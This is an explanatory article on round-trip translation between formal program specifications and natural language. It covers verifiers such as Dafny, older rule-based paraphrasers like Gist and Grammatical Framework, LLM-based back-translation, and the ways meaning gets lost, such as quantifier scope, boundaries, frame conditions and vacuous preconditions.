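# Round-Trip Translation Between Formal Specifications and Natural Language

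## What does translating a specification back into prose check?

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Somebody has to write that specification in a formal language, usually from a request in ordinary prose. In round-trip translation, a person or a machine checks that step by translating the specification back into prose and comparing the result with the request. Programs that paraphrased formal specifications in English date from the 1980s. Language models now do most of the translating in both directions, and they also write many of the specifications.

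A *requirement* is a natural-language statement of what someone wants. Programmers call it a docstring when it is attached to a piece of code. *Intent* is what the author of the requirement means, which can differ from what the requirement says. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], one person wants [1,2,3,4] and another wants [1,3,4], with both 2s removed, yet both might type the same sentence. *Formalization* is translation from prose into a formal language, and it is called autoformalization when a machine does it. *Back-translation*, which many papers call informalization, is translation from the formal language back into prose.

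### What a verifier proves

A specification for a single function usually consists of a precondition and a postcondition. The University of Washington's *CSE 331 Method Specifications Reference* defines a precondition as an assertion that must hold whenever someone calls the function, and a postcondition as one that must hold whenever the function returns. The caller is responsible for the precondition and the implementor for the postcondition. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function that finds the largest number in an array. Its precondition is that the array is not empty. Its postcondition is that the result is one of the elements and is at least as large as every element.

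Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Programmers write preconditions after the word `requires` and postconditions after `ensures`. According to the language's tutorial, Dafny (2023), the compiler turns the code and specification into one mathematical formula and passes it to an automatic prover. The prover is typically an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of values can make a set of logical formulas true. If the proof succeeds, the code meets the specification on every input the precondition permits, which testing could not establish. If the proof fails, the code may or may not be wrong. Lean, which comes up later for mathematics, is a proof assistant, a language for stating and proving theorems with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows.

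Suppose now that the requirement is "sort a list", and someone formalizes it like this:

```
method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |output| ==> output[i] <= output[j]
```

The `ensures` line requires that whenever one position in the output comes before another, the number at the earlier position is no larger than the number at the later one. In short, the output is in increasing order. An ordinary sorting routine satisfies this. So does a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list, because an empty list has no two positions that could be out of order. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, introduce the whole problem with this program, and teachers have long used a close relative of it. Appel (2013) had Princeton students rewrite the body of a sorting function so that it filled the array with zeros, and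 then prove that the result met the postcondition. (The function in that exercise sorts an array in place, and a program cannot empty an array of fixed length, hence the zeros.)

The specification lacks a second clause:

```
  ensures multiset(output) == multiset(input)
```

A multiset ignores order but counts copies, so this clause requires the output to hold the same items as the input, each the same number of times. The survey *Loop invariants* (2012) specifies sorting by the same two conditions, that the output is a permutation of the input and that it is in order. With both clauses, the empty list is correct only for an empty input. But Dafny also reports success on the version with only the ordering clause, and that report does not distinguish a real sorting routine from the program that throws its input away.

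### Why the verifier cannot check intent

In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm used two questions to distinguish validation from verification. As GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* words them, the validation question is "am I building the right product?" and the verification question is "am I building the product right?" Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, draw the distinction a little more sharply. For them, verification checks one description against another, such as code against a specification, while validation compares a description with what people need, which requires human judgment.

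A verifier takes a program and a specification as inputs. It does not take the requirement, and it could not take the intent, because intent is not a text. Lahiri (2024) concludes in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches intent, because one side of the comparison is informal. In the extreme case, every program satisfies the postcondition `ensures true`. Amster and colleagues used less extreme cases, 182 textbook-sized Dafny examples in which the requirement and specification deliberately disagree, and all of them verified.

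Mismatches of this kind also occur when nobody plants them, and people who are looking for them can miss them. Lahiri's 2024 paper examines a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the elements two arrays share. The specification requires that everything in the result occur in both arrays and that nothing occur twice. Human reviewers had given it their top label, "strong". Yet for the arrays [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], where the answer is 4 and 5, it also accepts [4] alone, [5] alone, or an empty list. This is the sorting fault again, and changing a single symbol fixes it, so that "if" in the first condition becomes "if and only if".

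In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write specifications in Verus, a verifier for Rust, for 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. They ran each specification against the contest's official tests and against inputs that competitors had devised to break one another's solutions. The best model's specifications passed on 77.8% of the problems. The other frontier models scored 51.1 to 57.8%, and sometimes failed on problems for which they could write correct code. These results date from May 2026, so newer models may well do better. The figures may also overstate accuracy, because a specification can pass a finite set of tests and still be wrong on other inputs.

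### Faithful, too weak, too strong

A function's behaviour can be written as a set of input-output pairs. Let *A* be the set of pairs that the specification allows and *I* the set that the author intends. For an input outside the precondition, every output is allowed, because the specification does not restrict the output there.

- The specification is *faithful* if *A* = *I*.
- It is *too weak* if *A* ⊄ *I*: it allows some unintended behaviour, so a wrong program can verify.
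- It is *too strong* if *I* ⊄ *A*: it forbids some intended behaviour, so a right program can fail to verify.

A specification can be too weak and too strong at once. If the author wants the input [3,1,3] sorted in ascending order with repeats kept, the only right answer is [1,3,3].

| Postcondition | Allows [ ] | Allows [1,3,3] | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing order | yes | yes | too weak |
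| Strictly increasing order, same items | no | no | too strong |
| Strictly increasing order | yes | no | both |
| Increasing order, same items | no | yes | faithful |

"Strictly" here means that each number must be larger than the one before, which no arrangement of [3,1,3] can satisfy.

Preconditions work the other way round, and this is easy to get wrong. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate with a function that finds the leftmost position of a number in a sorted array. One faulty precondition demands a strictly increasing array and so excludes [10,20,20,20,30], which is a perfectly valid input. A program proved correct under that precondition could return anything at all for that array. Demanding more of the input therefore demands less of the program, and by the definitions above the specification is too weak. (Agarwal and colleagues classify the fault differently, because they count which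 inputs the precondition accepts.)

Most papers express these ideas with the words *sound* and *complete*, but they disagree on which is which. Agarwal and colleagues, and Dai, Liu and colleagues in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), call a specification sound if it allows only intended behaviour (*A* ⊆ *I*) and complete if it allows all intended behaviour (*I* ⊆ *A*). Lahiri's 2026 article reverses the terms, so that a sound specification rejects no valid behaviour and a complete one rejects incorrect behaviour. In Clover, Sun and colleagues apply the words to the relation between specification and code, where soundness means that the code meets the specification and completeness means that the specification contains enough to rebuild equivalent code. Pezzè and Young had already noted in 2008 that writers on software used "sound" inconsistently,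 so "too weak" and "too strong" are safer terms.

### What the back-translation would say

A helpful and accurate back-translation of the one-clause sorting specification would read: "Returns a list of integers in which no number is larger than the one after it. The result need not contain the items of the input." Comparing this with "sort a list" shows that the specification leaves out the requirement to keep the input's items.

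The second of those sentences, however, describes something absent from the specification, so a translator working clause by clause has no particular reason to write it. Without it, the text becomes "returns a list in increasing order", which is accurate, but a hurried reader may take it to mean sorting. If the translator instead writes "returns *the* list in increasing order", the description matches the requirement even though the specification still lacks the missing clause.

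### The loops

If someone had already written a trusted specification, a solver could compare the new one with it. Round trips are for the more usual case where all anyone has is the requirement. The simplest goes from prose to formula to prose:

```
requirement --> specification --> back-translation
     |                                   |
     +-------- compare as prose ---------+
```

A person or a language model can judge whether the back-translated prose agrees with the original requirement. A *direct judge* is a model that skips the back-translation and compares the requirement with the specification itself. Amster and colleagues object that seeing the requirement first, such as "sort a list", biases the model toward reading the formula as a description of sorting. They propose *blind back-translation*, in which the model that writes the prose never receives the requirement.

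A pass in this loop may mean that the specification is faithful, but it may also mean that the back-translator wrote "the list" where "a list" was accurate, or that the judge accepted the difference. A failure may mean that the specification is wrong, that only the back-translation is wrong, or that the judge objected to a harmless change of wording. Sometimes the requirement itself is imprecise. "Sort a list" doesn't specify a direction, so a strict judge could flag "increasing" as an unauthorised addition.

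Another loop starts from the formula, and its last step, *re-formalization*, translates the prose into the formal language again:

```
specification --> back-translation --> re-formalization
      |                                       |
      +---------- equivalence check ----------+
```

An *equivalence check* is an attempt to prove that two formal statements hold in exactly the same cases. An SMT solver can do this by searching for a case where they differ, which it can return as a counterexample. If no such case exists, the statements are equivalent. For the sorting specifications with and without the second clause, one counterexample is the input [3,1,2] with an empty output. A solver's result is far more reliable than a judge's comparison of two paragraphs, but a solver or verifier sometimes fails to reach a result, so even equivalent statements can fail the check.

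Translating a specification into prose and back checks whether the translations preserve its meaning. The loop contains no requirement to compare the specification against. If a one-clause specification becomes "returns a list in increasing order" and then the same clause again, the check rightly passes, because the prose carried everything the formula contained. A failure means that one of the two translations changed the meaning, unless the solver merely failed to find a proof. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, point out that this type of loop, which Karia and colleagues ran on formulas generated from a grammar, measures how well a model translates. It does not produce a trustworthy formalization of a particular request.

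Amrollahi and colleagues therefore put the requirement at the front:

```
requirement --> specification --> back-translation --> re-formalization
                      |                                       |
                      +---------- equivalence check ----------+
```

Amrollahi and colleagues formalize a rule written in English, translate the formula back into prose, formalize that prose afresh, and have a solver compare the two formulas. Apart from the first step, this is the same as the previous diagram. The solver doesn't compare either formula with the original rule. In the sorting example, if the first formalization drops the same-items clause and the later two steps are accurate, both formulas lack the clause and the check passes. If the back-translator carelessly writes "the list" instead, the second formalization may well include the clause, in which case the solver finds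 the difference and the second mistake reveals the first. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the two formulas can agree with each other and still misrepresent the text, and they call agreement "necessary but not sufficient". Even "necessary" is a little strong, since a faithful first formula will fail the check whenever a later step garbles it.

The last arrangement is a triangle. Clover is the best-known example, and it checks every pair among docstring, specification and code:

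```
           docstring
          /         \
         /           \
 specification ----- code
```

A verifier checks that the code meets the specification. For the other checks, a language model rebuilds the docstring, specification or code from one of the other two, and the system compares the result with the original. Suppose the docstring reads "sorts the list", the code is a proper sorting routine, and the specification is the one-clause version. The code passes verification, but a specification rebuilt from the docstring should contain the second clause and fail to match the original. A failure shows that two of the three disagree or that a rebuilding step went wrong, and somebody still has to work out which. A pass shows that the three are consistent, but they could all be wrong in the same way if the same misreading of the request produced them.

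All of these loops compare one description with another, which in Pezzè and Young's terms is a kind of verification, although the loops are used to answer a question of validation. They reach intent only through the requirement or through a person who reads the back-translation and knows what was meant. Dai and colleagues add that language models' errors are often correlated, so agreement between outputs may reflect a *shared error*, in which two steps make the same mistake or compensating ones. When a specification departs from what its author meant, a round trip may therefore expose the mismatch or let the same error pass twice.

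## How did software turn specifications into English before language models?

A language model that translates a specification back into English may repeat a misreading made when the specification was written. Older programs instead used fixed rules to generate English from the formula and a hand-built vocabulary, without receiving the original requirement. Their sentences were often clumsy, but some helped people find real errors.

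### Gist and the one-pier harbour

Gist was a high-level specification language under development at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. *GIST English Generator* (Swartout, 1982) described a program that paraphrased Gist specifications into English. Swartout's reason for building it was that specifications in Gist, like those in every other formal language, were unreadable. The syntax was strange, and the notation left out anything redundant, followed no theme, and did not record why a rule was there. Distant parts of a specification could also affect each other without any visible sign. The program dealt with the syntax, the missing redundancy and some of the ordering.

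Balzer, Cohen and Swartout (1983), in *Tools for Specification Validation and Understanding*, wanted customers to be able to read the specification, which was in effect their contract with the programmers. They also thought that a second view of the text could help specification writers debug it and newcomers learn Gist.

The program translated a Gist specification in three passes. It first turned each construct into a case frame, a record of who does what to what. It then merged related frames, so that separate statements about a ship's cargo, destination and berth became one sentence. Finally, it printed the English. It took much of the wording from names in the specification. If an attribute had the same name as its type, as in `type auto (Engine | engine)`, the program treated it as a part and printed "Each auto has an engine". An action called `MoveShip` supplied the verb "move". The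 specification's writer only had to indicate which attributes to read as verbs, so that `Handle` gave "Each pier handles one cargo", and which role each parameter of an action played.

One specification described the manager of a harbour. It contained this line:

```
type port(Pier | pier ::unique);
```

The program printed "Each port has one pier. Each pier belongs to one port." The specification's author immediately saw his mistake, because a port should have several piers. The second sentence came from the word `::unique`, but the first came from a default in Gist, which gives each port exactly one pier unless the writer specifies otherwise. This default made the specification too strong, because it ruled out ordinary ports. The author added `:multiple`, and the sentence became "Each port has multiple piers."

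The paraphrase helped because it put into words something that had no symbol in the source. Balzer and colleagues expected it to help people who did not know Gist, and were surprised that it also helped experienced Gist writers find errors. Their evidence is their own experience with the tool, not a trial that counted errors found and missed.

The harbour paraphrase also contains a fault that readers can see only by combining several sentences. A ship can move to a pier only if the pier is the one in the manager's port and the ship is already in that pier's slip. Since each port has one pier and each pier has one slip, a ship can only move to where it already is. The revised specification has a different precondition. Swartout listed such interactions among the things that make specifications unreadable, and sentence-by-sentence translation leaves readers to work them out.

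Balzer and colleagues therefore added a symbolic evaluator, which runs a specification on unspecified inputs to find out what it permits, and a program that described the results in English. Translating those results directly did not work. Swartout's *The GIST Behavior Explainer* reports that readers need a summary of an execution and that the proofs inside it need restating.

### One tree for the formula and the sentence

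The Gist paraphraser translated only from formula to English. Grammatical Framework (GF) is a language for writing grammars whose rules can, in principle, be used to translate in both directions. In 2002 Hähnle, Johannisson and Ranta, in *An Authoring Tool for Informal and Formal Requirements Specifications*, applied GF to the Object Constraint Language (OCL), a notation for attaching conditions to the classes in a software design. They planned to build the tool into KeY, a project to bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering.

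A GF grammar has an *abstract syntax*, which lists the kinds of things one can talk about and the functions that combine them into a tree. It also has one or more *concrete syntaxes*, each with a rule for turning each function into text. Hähnle and colleagues wrote one concrete syntax for OCL and another for English.

Their example is a queue of integers with an operation `getFirst`, which returns the item at the front. Its precondition is `self.size() > 0`. With the names simplified, the tree for this is `greater(size(self), 0)`, and these are the rules it needs:

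| Part of the tree | OCL rule | English rule |
|---|---|---|
| `self` | self | the queue |
| `0` | 0 | zero |
| `size(X)` | X.size() | the size of X |
| `greater(X, Y)` | X > Y | X is greater than Y |

A person translating by hand starts at the innermost part and works outwards. `self` becomes "the queue", because the tree records that the object is a queue. The rule for `size` turns that into "the size of the queue". The rule for `greater` puts this on the left and "zero" on the right, which gives "the size of the queue is greater than zero". Each rule uses only the text of the parts below it, so every phrase can be traced to a specific place in the tree.

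To translate back, the software uses the English column in reverse. The words "is greater than" can only come from `greater`, and "the size of" only from `size`, so the software can rebuild the whole tree from the sentence. The OCL column then gives the original formula. This round trip from formula to English and back always works if the rules never produce the same sentence from two different trees.

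The grammar for the queue did not meet that condition. In OCL, `asSequence()` converts the queue to a standard sequence, and Hähnle and colleagues left the conversion out of the English because it would not interest a reader. The grammar therefore translates the postcondition of `getFirst`, `result = self.asSequence()->first`, as "the result is equal to the first element of the queue". But the rule for `getFirst` itself also produces "the first element of the queue", so the postcondition `result = self.getFirst()` would get the same English, even though it requires only that `getFirst` return what `getFirst` returns.

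In practice, the 2002 grammar could not be used for parsing. One of its rules let an integer stand where a real number was expected without changing any words, so GF's parser could have applied it forever. Instead, the user built the tree by choosing from menus while the editor displayed the OCL and the English side by side. The two texts agreed because both came from the same tree, rather than one being translated into the other.

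Three years later, in *Translating OCL to Natural Language*, Burke and Johannisson tried the approach on existing specifications for the programming interface of Java Card, a version of Java for smart cards. They used a separate OCL parser to build the trees. The first output for a PIN check was one very long sentence, ending with "the tryCounter of the ownerPIN is equal to the maxTries of the ownerPIN". They added bullet points and generated vocabulary from the class diagrams, so that a method called `isValidated` became "is validated". Some phrases still needed editing by hand. For example, the generated phrase for `maxTries` used "max" and "tries", and somebody had to replace it before the program could print "the try counter is equal to the maximum number of tries".

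Burke and Johannisson considered the result acceptable to a human reader, but one of the bullets reads "arrayCompare (the pin, 0, pin, offset, length) on Util is equal to 0". This is the main part of the check, which compares the stored PIN with the one the user typed. A reader has to know that 0 means the two match, and that "the pin" is the stored PIN while "pin", in italics, is the typed one.

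### Controlled English

A controlled language avoids some of this by using a restricted English as the formal notation. Attempto Controlled English (ACE), which dates from the 1990s, limits grammar and vocabulary so that a program can convert each permitted sentence into logic in only one way. Fuchs and Schwitter designed it for people who have to write requirements for a business's software and who know the business but not logic (*Attempto Controlled English (ACE)*).

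ACE settles any remaining ambiguity with fixed rules. In "The customer enters a card with a code", the phrase "with a code" could describe the card or the act of entering. ACE always attaches it to the verb, then shows the user a paraphrase with the grouping marked, "the customer {enters a card with a code}". If that grouping is wrong, the user has to rewrite the sentence, for instance as "enters a card that carries a code". This is a small round trip from English to logic and back, in which the user checks whether the paraphrase matches what they meant.

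People later used ACE to read and write ontologies, which are formal catalogues of concepts and their relations. Kuhn (2008) built *AceWiki*, a wiki based on a two-way mapping between ACE and most of OWL, the standard ontology language. Its users write "every man is a human" instead of declaring "man" a subclass of "human". *A Multilingual Semantic Wiki Based on Attempto Controlled English and Grammatical Framework* (2013) cites a study that found ACE easier to understand and use than OWL's standard notations.

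Kuhn asked 20 people, mostly students and graduates without a background in logic, to add facts to the wiki. They wrote 186 sentences, of which he judged 148 (80%) correct and sensible. About a quarter of the 38 faulty ones were like "a city is a landscape-element". Most English speakers would read that as a claim about all cities, but under ACE's rules it means that at least one city is a landscape-element. Kuhn was testing how people write ACE, but the same problem would matter in a back-translation, because a reader who hasn't learned the rules can misread a sentence that has exactly one official meaning.

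### Text from machine-checked proofs

Other programs of the period produced English from proofs. In 1995 Coscoy, Kahn and Théry devised a way to do this for Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. *Activating Natural*, in Coq's manual, documents a command that printed a proof in English or French. *Verbalization of High-Level Formal Proofs* (Holland-Minkley, Barzilay and Constable, 1999) reports that the Coq generator produced text for every elementary step and merged neighbouring steps only if they had the same logical form. This makes for long texts, since even a short proof can have many elementary steps, such as one with 674 in Nuprl, the system that Holland-Minkley and colleagues used.

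They translated Nuprl's larger steps, called tactics, instead. To find out how people describe tactics, they had nine participants write 52 English versions of formal proofs. In 64% of the matches between proof and text, one tactic corresponded to one sentence. These texts served as models for the generator, so the study did not test the generator's output.

For checking intent, the theorem matters more than the proof, because the proof checker has already validated the proof. But the old generators often just copied the theorem's symbols. One of the Nuprl texts states that, for integers *a* and *b* and a natural number *c*, (*a* −− *b*) −− *c* = *a* −− (*b* + *c*). The operation "−−" gives zero whenever ordinary subtraction would give a negative number, but the generated text doesn't define it. A reader who took it for a minus sign would accept the statement as a familiar fact about subtraction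 and misunderstand it.

Software of this kind is also easy to lose. *Coqatoo* (2017), a later attempt at the same task, notes that the two environments containing Coscoy, Kahn and Théry's generator are no longer maintained. The last version of the newer one dates from 2003.

### Informath

Rule-based translation has nevertheless continued. In *Symbolic Informalization*, Ranta (2026) presents Informath, which uses GF to translate formal mathematics into English, French, German and Swedish. Informath first translates statements from the proof assistants Lean, Rocq and Agda into Dedukti, a minimal formal language that serves as a common hub. One example in Lean ends with `forall b : Int, even (a * b + b * c)`. In the English version, *a* and *c* are assumed to be odd integers, and the last sentence is "Then ab + bc is even for all integers b."

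Ranta is answering critics who consider rule-based output rigid, the tools hard to build, and the work specific to one formal language. Informath's output is less rigid than the Java Card sentences. A core grammar follows Dedukti almost symbol for symbol, and further rules rewrite its sentences, turning "x is even or x is odd" into "x is even or odd". The program often produces thousands of versions of a statement and ranks them, penalizing length, complexity and each additional way of parsing the sentence. It uses "either" and "both" as brackets, to show which parts of a sentence belong together, and it avoids sentences such as "every number is not even", which people read in different ways.

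Ranta requires each rewritten version to convert back to the core expression it came from. This is weaker than full reversibility, because mathematicians use some words for several concepts and the conversion back to Dedukti can therefore return several formulas. The original should always be among them, and a type checker has to discard the ones that do not fit.

Much also depends on the *symbol table*, in which users assign phrases to their formal concepts. The entry for divisibility is:

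```
Div : "#1 divides #2" | "#2 is divisible by #1"
```

If somebody swaps the two numbers, the formula for "3 divides 6" comes out as "6 divides 3". Informath checks that an entry has the right number and kind of arguments, but both arguments here are numbers, so the faulty entry passes. The program uses the same entry to translate back, so "6 divides 3" returns to the original formula and the round trip succeeds even though the English is false.

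Names raise a similar problem. If a specification's definition of the predicate `sorted` is wrong, a translator that prints "the output is sorted" conveys what the author intended instead of what the formula requires. The reader also needs to see the definition in English.

### A trusted half for the loop?

Ranta proposes pairing such a translator with a language model. The model formalizes a request, and Informath translates the result into ordinary language so the user can check it without reading code. Ranta concedes that no program can check the English automatically, so he wants the tool that produces it to be reliable and open to inspection. Language models could also draft the symbol tables. Someone would have to check the tables independently, but a table is a limited list, whereas a language model that back-translates keeps producing new text to check.

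Given the sorting specification with only the ordering clause, a rule-based translator would print something like "for all positions i and j in the output, if i comes before j, then the item at i is at most the item at j". It would not write "returns *the* list in increasing order", because its inputs include neither the request nor the idea of sorting. In that respect it is a blind back-translator, and nobody can accidentally reveal the request to it.

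The reader still has to recognize this as increasing order, and then notice that nothing connects the output with the input. The harbour example, in which Gist's paraphraser put a default into words, suggests a partial remedy. A rule could likewise print "the output need not depend on the input" whenever no postcondition mentions the input, which a program can check from the specification's text. The rule would not catch the GPT-4 specification for shared elements that Lahiri examined, which is too weak even though it mentions both input arrays.

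Deterministic translation into English is more useful when a person compares the English with the request than when a solver compares the original formula with one translated back from the English. If one reversible grammar does both translations, the two formulas match regardless of what the specification contains, so a match gives no information about the specification. If a language model translates the English back instead, a mismatch suggests that the English was ambiguous or that the model misread it, which is useful for testing the English. But a deterministic translator will never make the kind of accidental error, such as writing "the list" for "a list", that can reveal a missing clause.

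There it can serve as the trusted half of the round trip, as long as the table is right and the converter covers the language. In a case study on a textbook of advanced mathematics, the automatic conversion from Agda to Dedukti added so much technical material that the researcher converted the code by hand. The English then described the hand-converted version, so its accuracy about the original depended on the researcher's care. Program specifications in Dafny or Verus would need their own converters and a vocabulary for each project. It is also unclear whether people reading the generated English would notice that a specification is wrong. Kuhn's 20 participants and Holland-Minkley's nine were writing, and neither experiment measured this.

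## Which parts of a specification's meaning get lost in prose?

An accurate back-translation can still give its reader the wrong idea of the formula. The risk is greatest for the order of "every" and "some", the endpoints of a range, what a program must leave unchanged, and preconditions that no input can meet. In each case, a natural English sentence fits two different formulas, and one well-chosen input shows the difference.

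### Quantifier scope

The sentence "a key opens every door" fits both of these:

```
forall d :: exists k :: opens(k, d)      door by door
exists k :: forall d :: opens(k, d)      master key
```

The sentence "A key opens every door" can mean that each door has a key that opens it, possibly a different key for each door, or that one key opens all the doors. Linguists call this a difference of quantifier scope.

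With two keys and two doors, there are 16 possible arrangements, because each key either opens each door or doesn't. A given door has a working key in three of the four ways the two keys can behave on it, so both doors have one in 3 × 3 = 9 arrangements. There is no master key if each key fails on at least one door, which also happens in 9 arrangements, so the other 7 have a master key. All 7 are among the 9 where both doors have a working key, because a master key opens every door. The two readings therefore differ in only two arrangements, those where each key opens just one door and the two keys open different doors. With three keys and three doors, the readings differ in 174 of 512 arrangements, about a third instead of an eighth. Someone who tries out a sentence on a very small example can easily miss the difference.

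A formula that only requires every door to have a key is too weak if the author wants a master key that opens them all, while a formula that requires a master key is too strong if separate keys would do.

Grammar does not settle which reading a speaker means. The linguistics survey *Quantifier Scope Ambiguities* gives the example "In this office somebody speaks every official language of the UNO", which could mean that one person speaks all six languages or that the staff speak all six between them. People tend to follow the order of the words, which would give the master-key reading in the keys example.

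Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, tested whether seven language models do the same. They placed sentences like "A child climbed every tree" after a short story in which either one child climbed all the trees or different children climbed different trees, then measured the probability each model assigned to the sentence. For English sentences of this form, four models assigned a clearly higher probability after the story with different children, and the other three showed no clear difference. The models were old and small (at most 7 billion parameters), so the result may not hold for current ones. If it does, a model could write "a key opens every door" for a formula that allows a different key for each door, and a person would read it as saying that one key opens them all.

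Researchers have also tested translation from ambiguous English into logic. *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (2023) reports that models that sometimes produced the formula for one of two readings tended never to produce the other. Newer models do better when prompted for every reading, but they still miss some. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) used requirements about what agents can bring about, such as "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area". This could mean that each rover can do so alone or that the rovers can do so only as a team, and a correct answer had to include both formulas. GPT-5.4 scored 0.68 on the 31 requirements with two readings, whereas systems scored 0.85 to 0.88 on those with one. Models typically merged the two readings or returned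 only one. The margin of error with 31 items is about 0.17 either way, but every system tested scored much lower on requirements with two readings than on those with one.

A smaller test in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) supports the same conclusion. ChatGPT recovered 11 of the 14 valid readings of five ambiguous requirements about timing, and for one requirement it missed both valid readings. All these experiments on logic start from English. A back-translator starts from a formula with a single meaning, so it has no ambiguity to resolve, but it can easily produce an ambiguous sentence.

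The program in *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a hand-built English grammar to derive the possible readings of a sentence, and accepts a formula if a solver proves it equivalent to any of them. This avoids rejecting a formula merely because it differs from the one reading in an answer key. The paper cites an audit of formalization datasets in which up to 48% of sentences had several legitimate readings. But the program would accept both formulas for the keys and doors, so it cannot show an author which one matches the intent. It also accepted some readings that people rarely have in mind, such as "no A is P" for "some A is not P". Under that reading, "some item is not in stock" would mean that nothing is in stock. If a warehouse has one item in stock and another sold out, the sentence is true under the usual reading but false under this one.

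### Boundary cases

| Boundary | Formula | Sentence that blurs it | Longer sentence | Input that separates the readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict or not | `lo <= x < hi` | x is between lo and hi | x is at least lo and less than hi | lo = 1, hi = 5, x = 5 |
| First or last | `a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]` | c is a without the element at one end | c holds every element of a except the last | a = [1,2,3] |
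| Empty input | `ok <==> forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] > 0` | ok reports whether all the readings are positive | ok is true if no reading is zero or negative, and so also if there are no readings | a = [ ] |
| Ties | `0 <= p < a.Length && forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[p]` | p is the position of the largest item | p is a position that holds the largest value; if there are several, any of them will do | a = [5,9,9] |

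Most inputs don't separate these readings. For x = 3, strictness makes no difference, and [5,9,7] has no tie. A reader who checks the short sentence against a typical example will find nothing wrong with it. (The wording of thresholds in statutes raises the same problem as the first row.)

The formula in the second row comes from Amster and colleagues, who used it as a faulty specification for a method that should remove the *front* element of an array. Their blind back-translator described the result as all the elements except the last, and the judge caught the mismatch. A distinction like this takes few extra words in English, so a careful translator has little reason to leave it out.

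Small numerical changes may still be harder to catch in prose. Amster and colleagues altered numbers, or switched inequalities between strict and non-strict, only in their Lean examples, where these changes account for 343 of the 665 faulty statements. On Lean, a judge that compared the requirement with a back-translation caught 88.4% of the faulty statements, while a judge that read the formula itself, with the same guidance, caught 95.9%. On two other proof assistants, Isabelle and Rocq, most of the faulty statements were negations of the correct one, and the judge using the back-translation trailed by at most 3.3 percentage points. The larger gap on Lean fits the idea that numerical changes are harder to catch in prose, but the three sets of examples also differ in other ways.

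A specification can also leave a choice open on purpose, as with ties. The formula in the last row allows position 1 or 2 for [5,9,9], and its author may be happy with either. In other cases the freedom is accidental. Dai and colleagues give a formula that allows the intended result of 1 for the list [6,0,1,2,3] but also allows −1. A back-translation that mentions only the expected answer leaves out the other allowed result in both cases, so its reader cannot tell a harmless choice from a mistake.

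### Frame conditions

A bank transfer has to change two balances. This specification, with the accounts stored in an array, gets both of them right:

```
method Transfer(balance: array<int>, a: int, b: int, amount: int)
  requires 0 <= a < balance.Length && 0 <= b < balance.Length && a != b
  requires 0 <= amount <= balance[a]
  modifies balance
  ensures balance[a] == old(balance[a]) - amount
  ensures balance[b] == old(balance[b]) + amount
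```

Here `old` refers to a value before the call. The `modifies` clause lists what the method may change, and Dafny forbids changes to any existing object that is not on the list. But the list has to include the array, since two of its entries must change, and Dafny then permits changes to all of them. To protect the other customers, the specification needs a *frame condition*, a statement of what must stay unchanged:

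```
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < balance.Length && i != a && i != b
            ==> balance[i] == old(balance[i])
```

Prose can lose a specification's frame condition, the clause that says what must stay unchanged. "Transfers the amount from account a to account b" is a natural description of a transfer specification whether or not it requires all other balances to stay the same. Without that requirement, a fuller description would be: "Lowers account a's balance by the amount and raises account b's by the same amount. Any other balance may change to anything." Suppose the balances are [100, 50, 30] and somebody moves 20 from account 0 to account 1. Both specifications allow [80, 70, 30], but the one without the frame condition also allows [80, 70, 0].

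In their 1995 discussion of the frame problem in procedure specifications, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter argued that ordinary preconditions and postconditions offer no concise way to require that a procedure change only what it has to. Specifications that do require this become long and hard to maintain. A clause-by-clause English translation is just as long, so a translator is tempted to shorten the clauses about what stays the same to "nothing else changes", or to leave them out.

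Specifications need frame conditions for failures too. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to specify the fixes for 500 real issues in open-source Python projects, each in three formal languages and in structured English. One of the formal languages, Nagini, has separate postconditions for normal returns and for exceptions, so a specification can require that a failed operation leave an object exactly as it was. The sentence "If the deletion fails, the method raises an error" loses this requirement unless it adds "and leaves the object unchanged." If a program clears the object's identifier, the database then refuses the deletion, and the method raises an error, the program satisfies the shorter sentence but violates the requirement.

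### Guarantees that never apply

Suppose a transport company's requirement is "Passengers under 18 and passengers 65 or over travel free". A formalizer that carries the word "and" straight into the logic might write:

```
method Fare(age: int) returns (fare: int)
  requires age < 18 && age >= 65
  ensures fare == 0
```

Nobody is both under 18 and over 64, so no input meets the precondition and the guarantee is *vacuous*. A method that always charges 50 satisfies this specification, and would still satisfy it if the postcondition were replaced with any other, even an absurd one. Yet a back-translator could reasonably write "For passengers under 18 and 65 or over, the fare is zero", which is nearly the original requirement. Under that requirement, a ten-year-old travels free, but the specification allows any fare. A clearer translation is "If a passenger is both under 18 and at least 65, which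 is impossible, the fare is zero. The specification guarantees nothing for anyone else."

Preconditions can also be too narrow without being contradictory. One faulty specification used by Amster and colleagues, for a method that swaps two integers, requires the first integer to be 0. The description "swaps two integers" omits this restriction, which "swaps two integers, provided the first is zero" would include. The inputs 5 and 7 distinguish the two descriptions because only the first description allows them. Such faults may be uncommon in practice. When Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write specifications from the issue and the code alone, auditors found that 0.8 to 5.0% of the specifications, depending on the formal language, had preconditions that excluded legitimate inputs.

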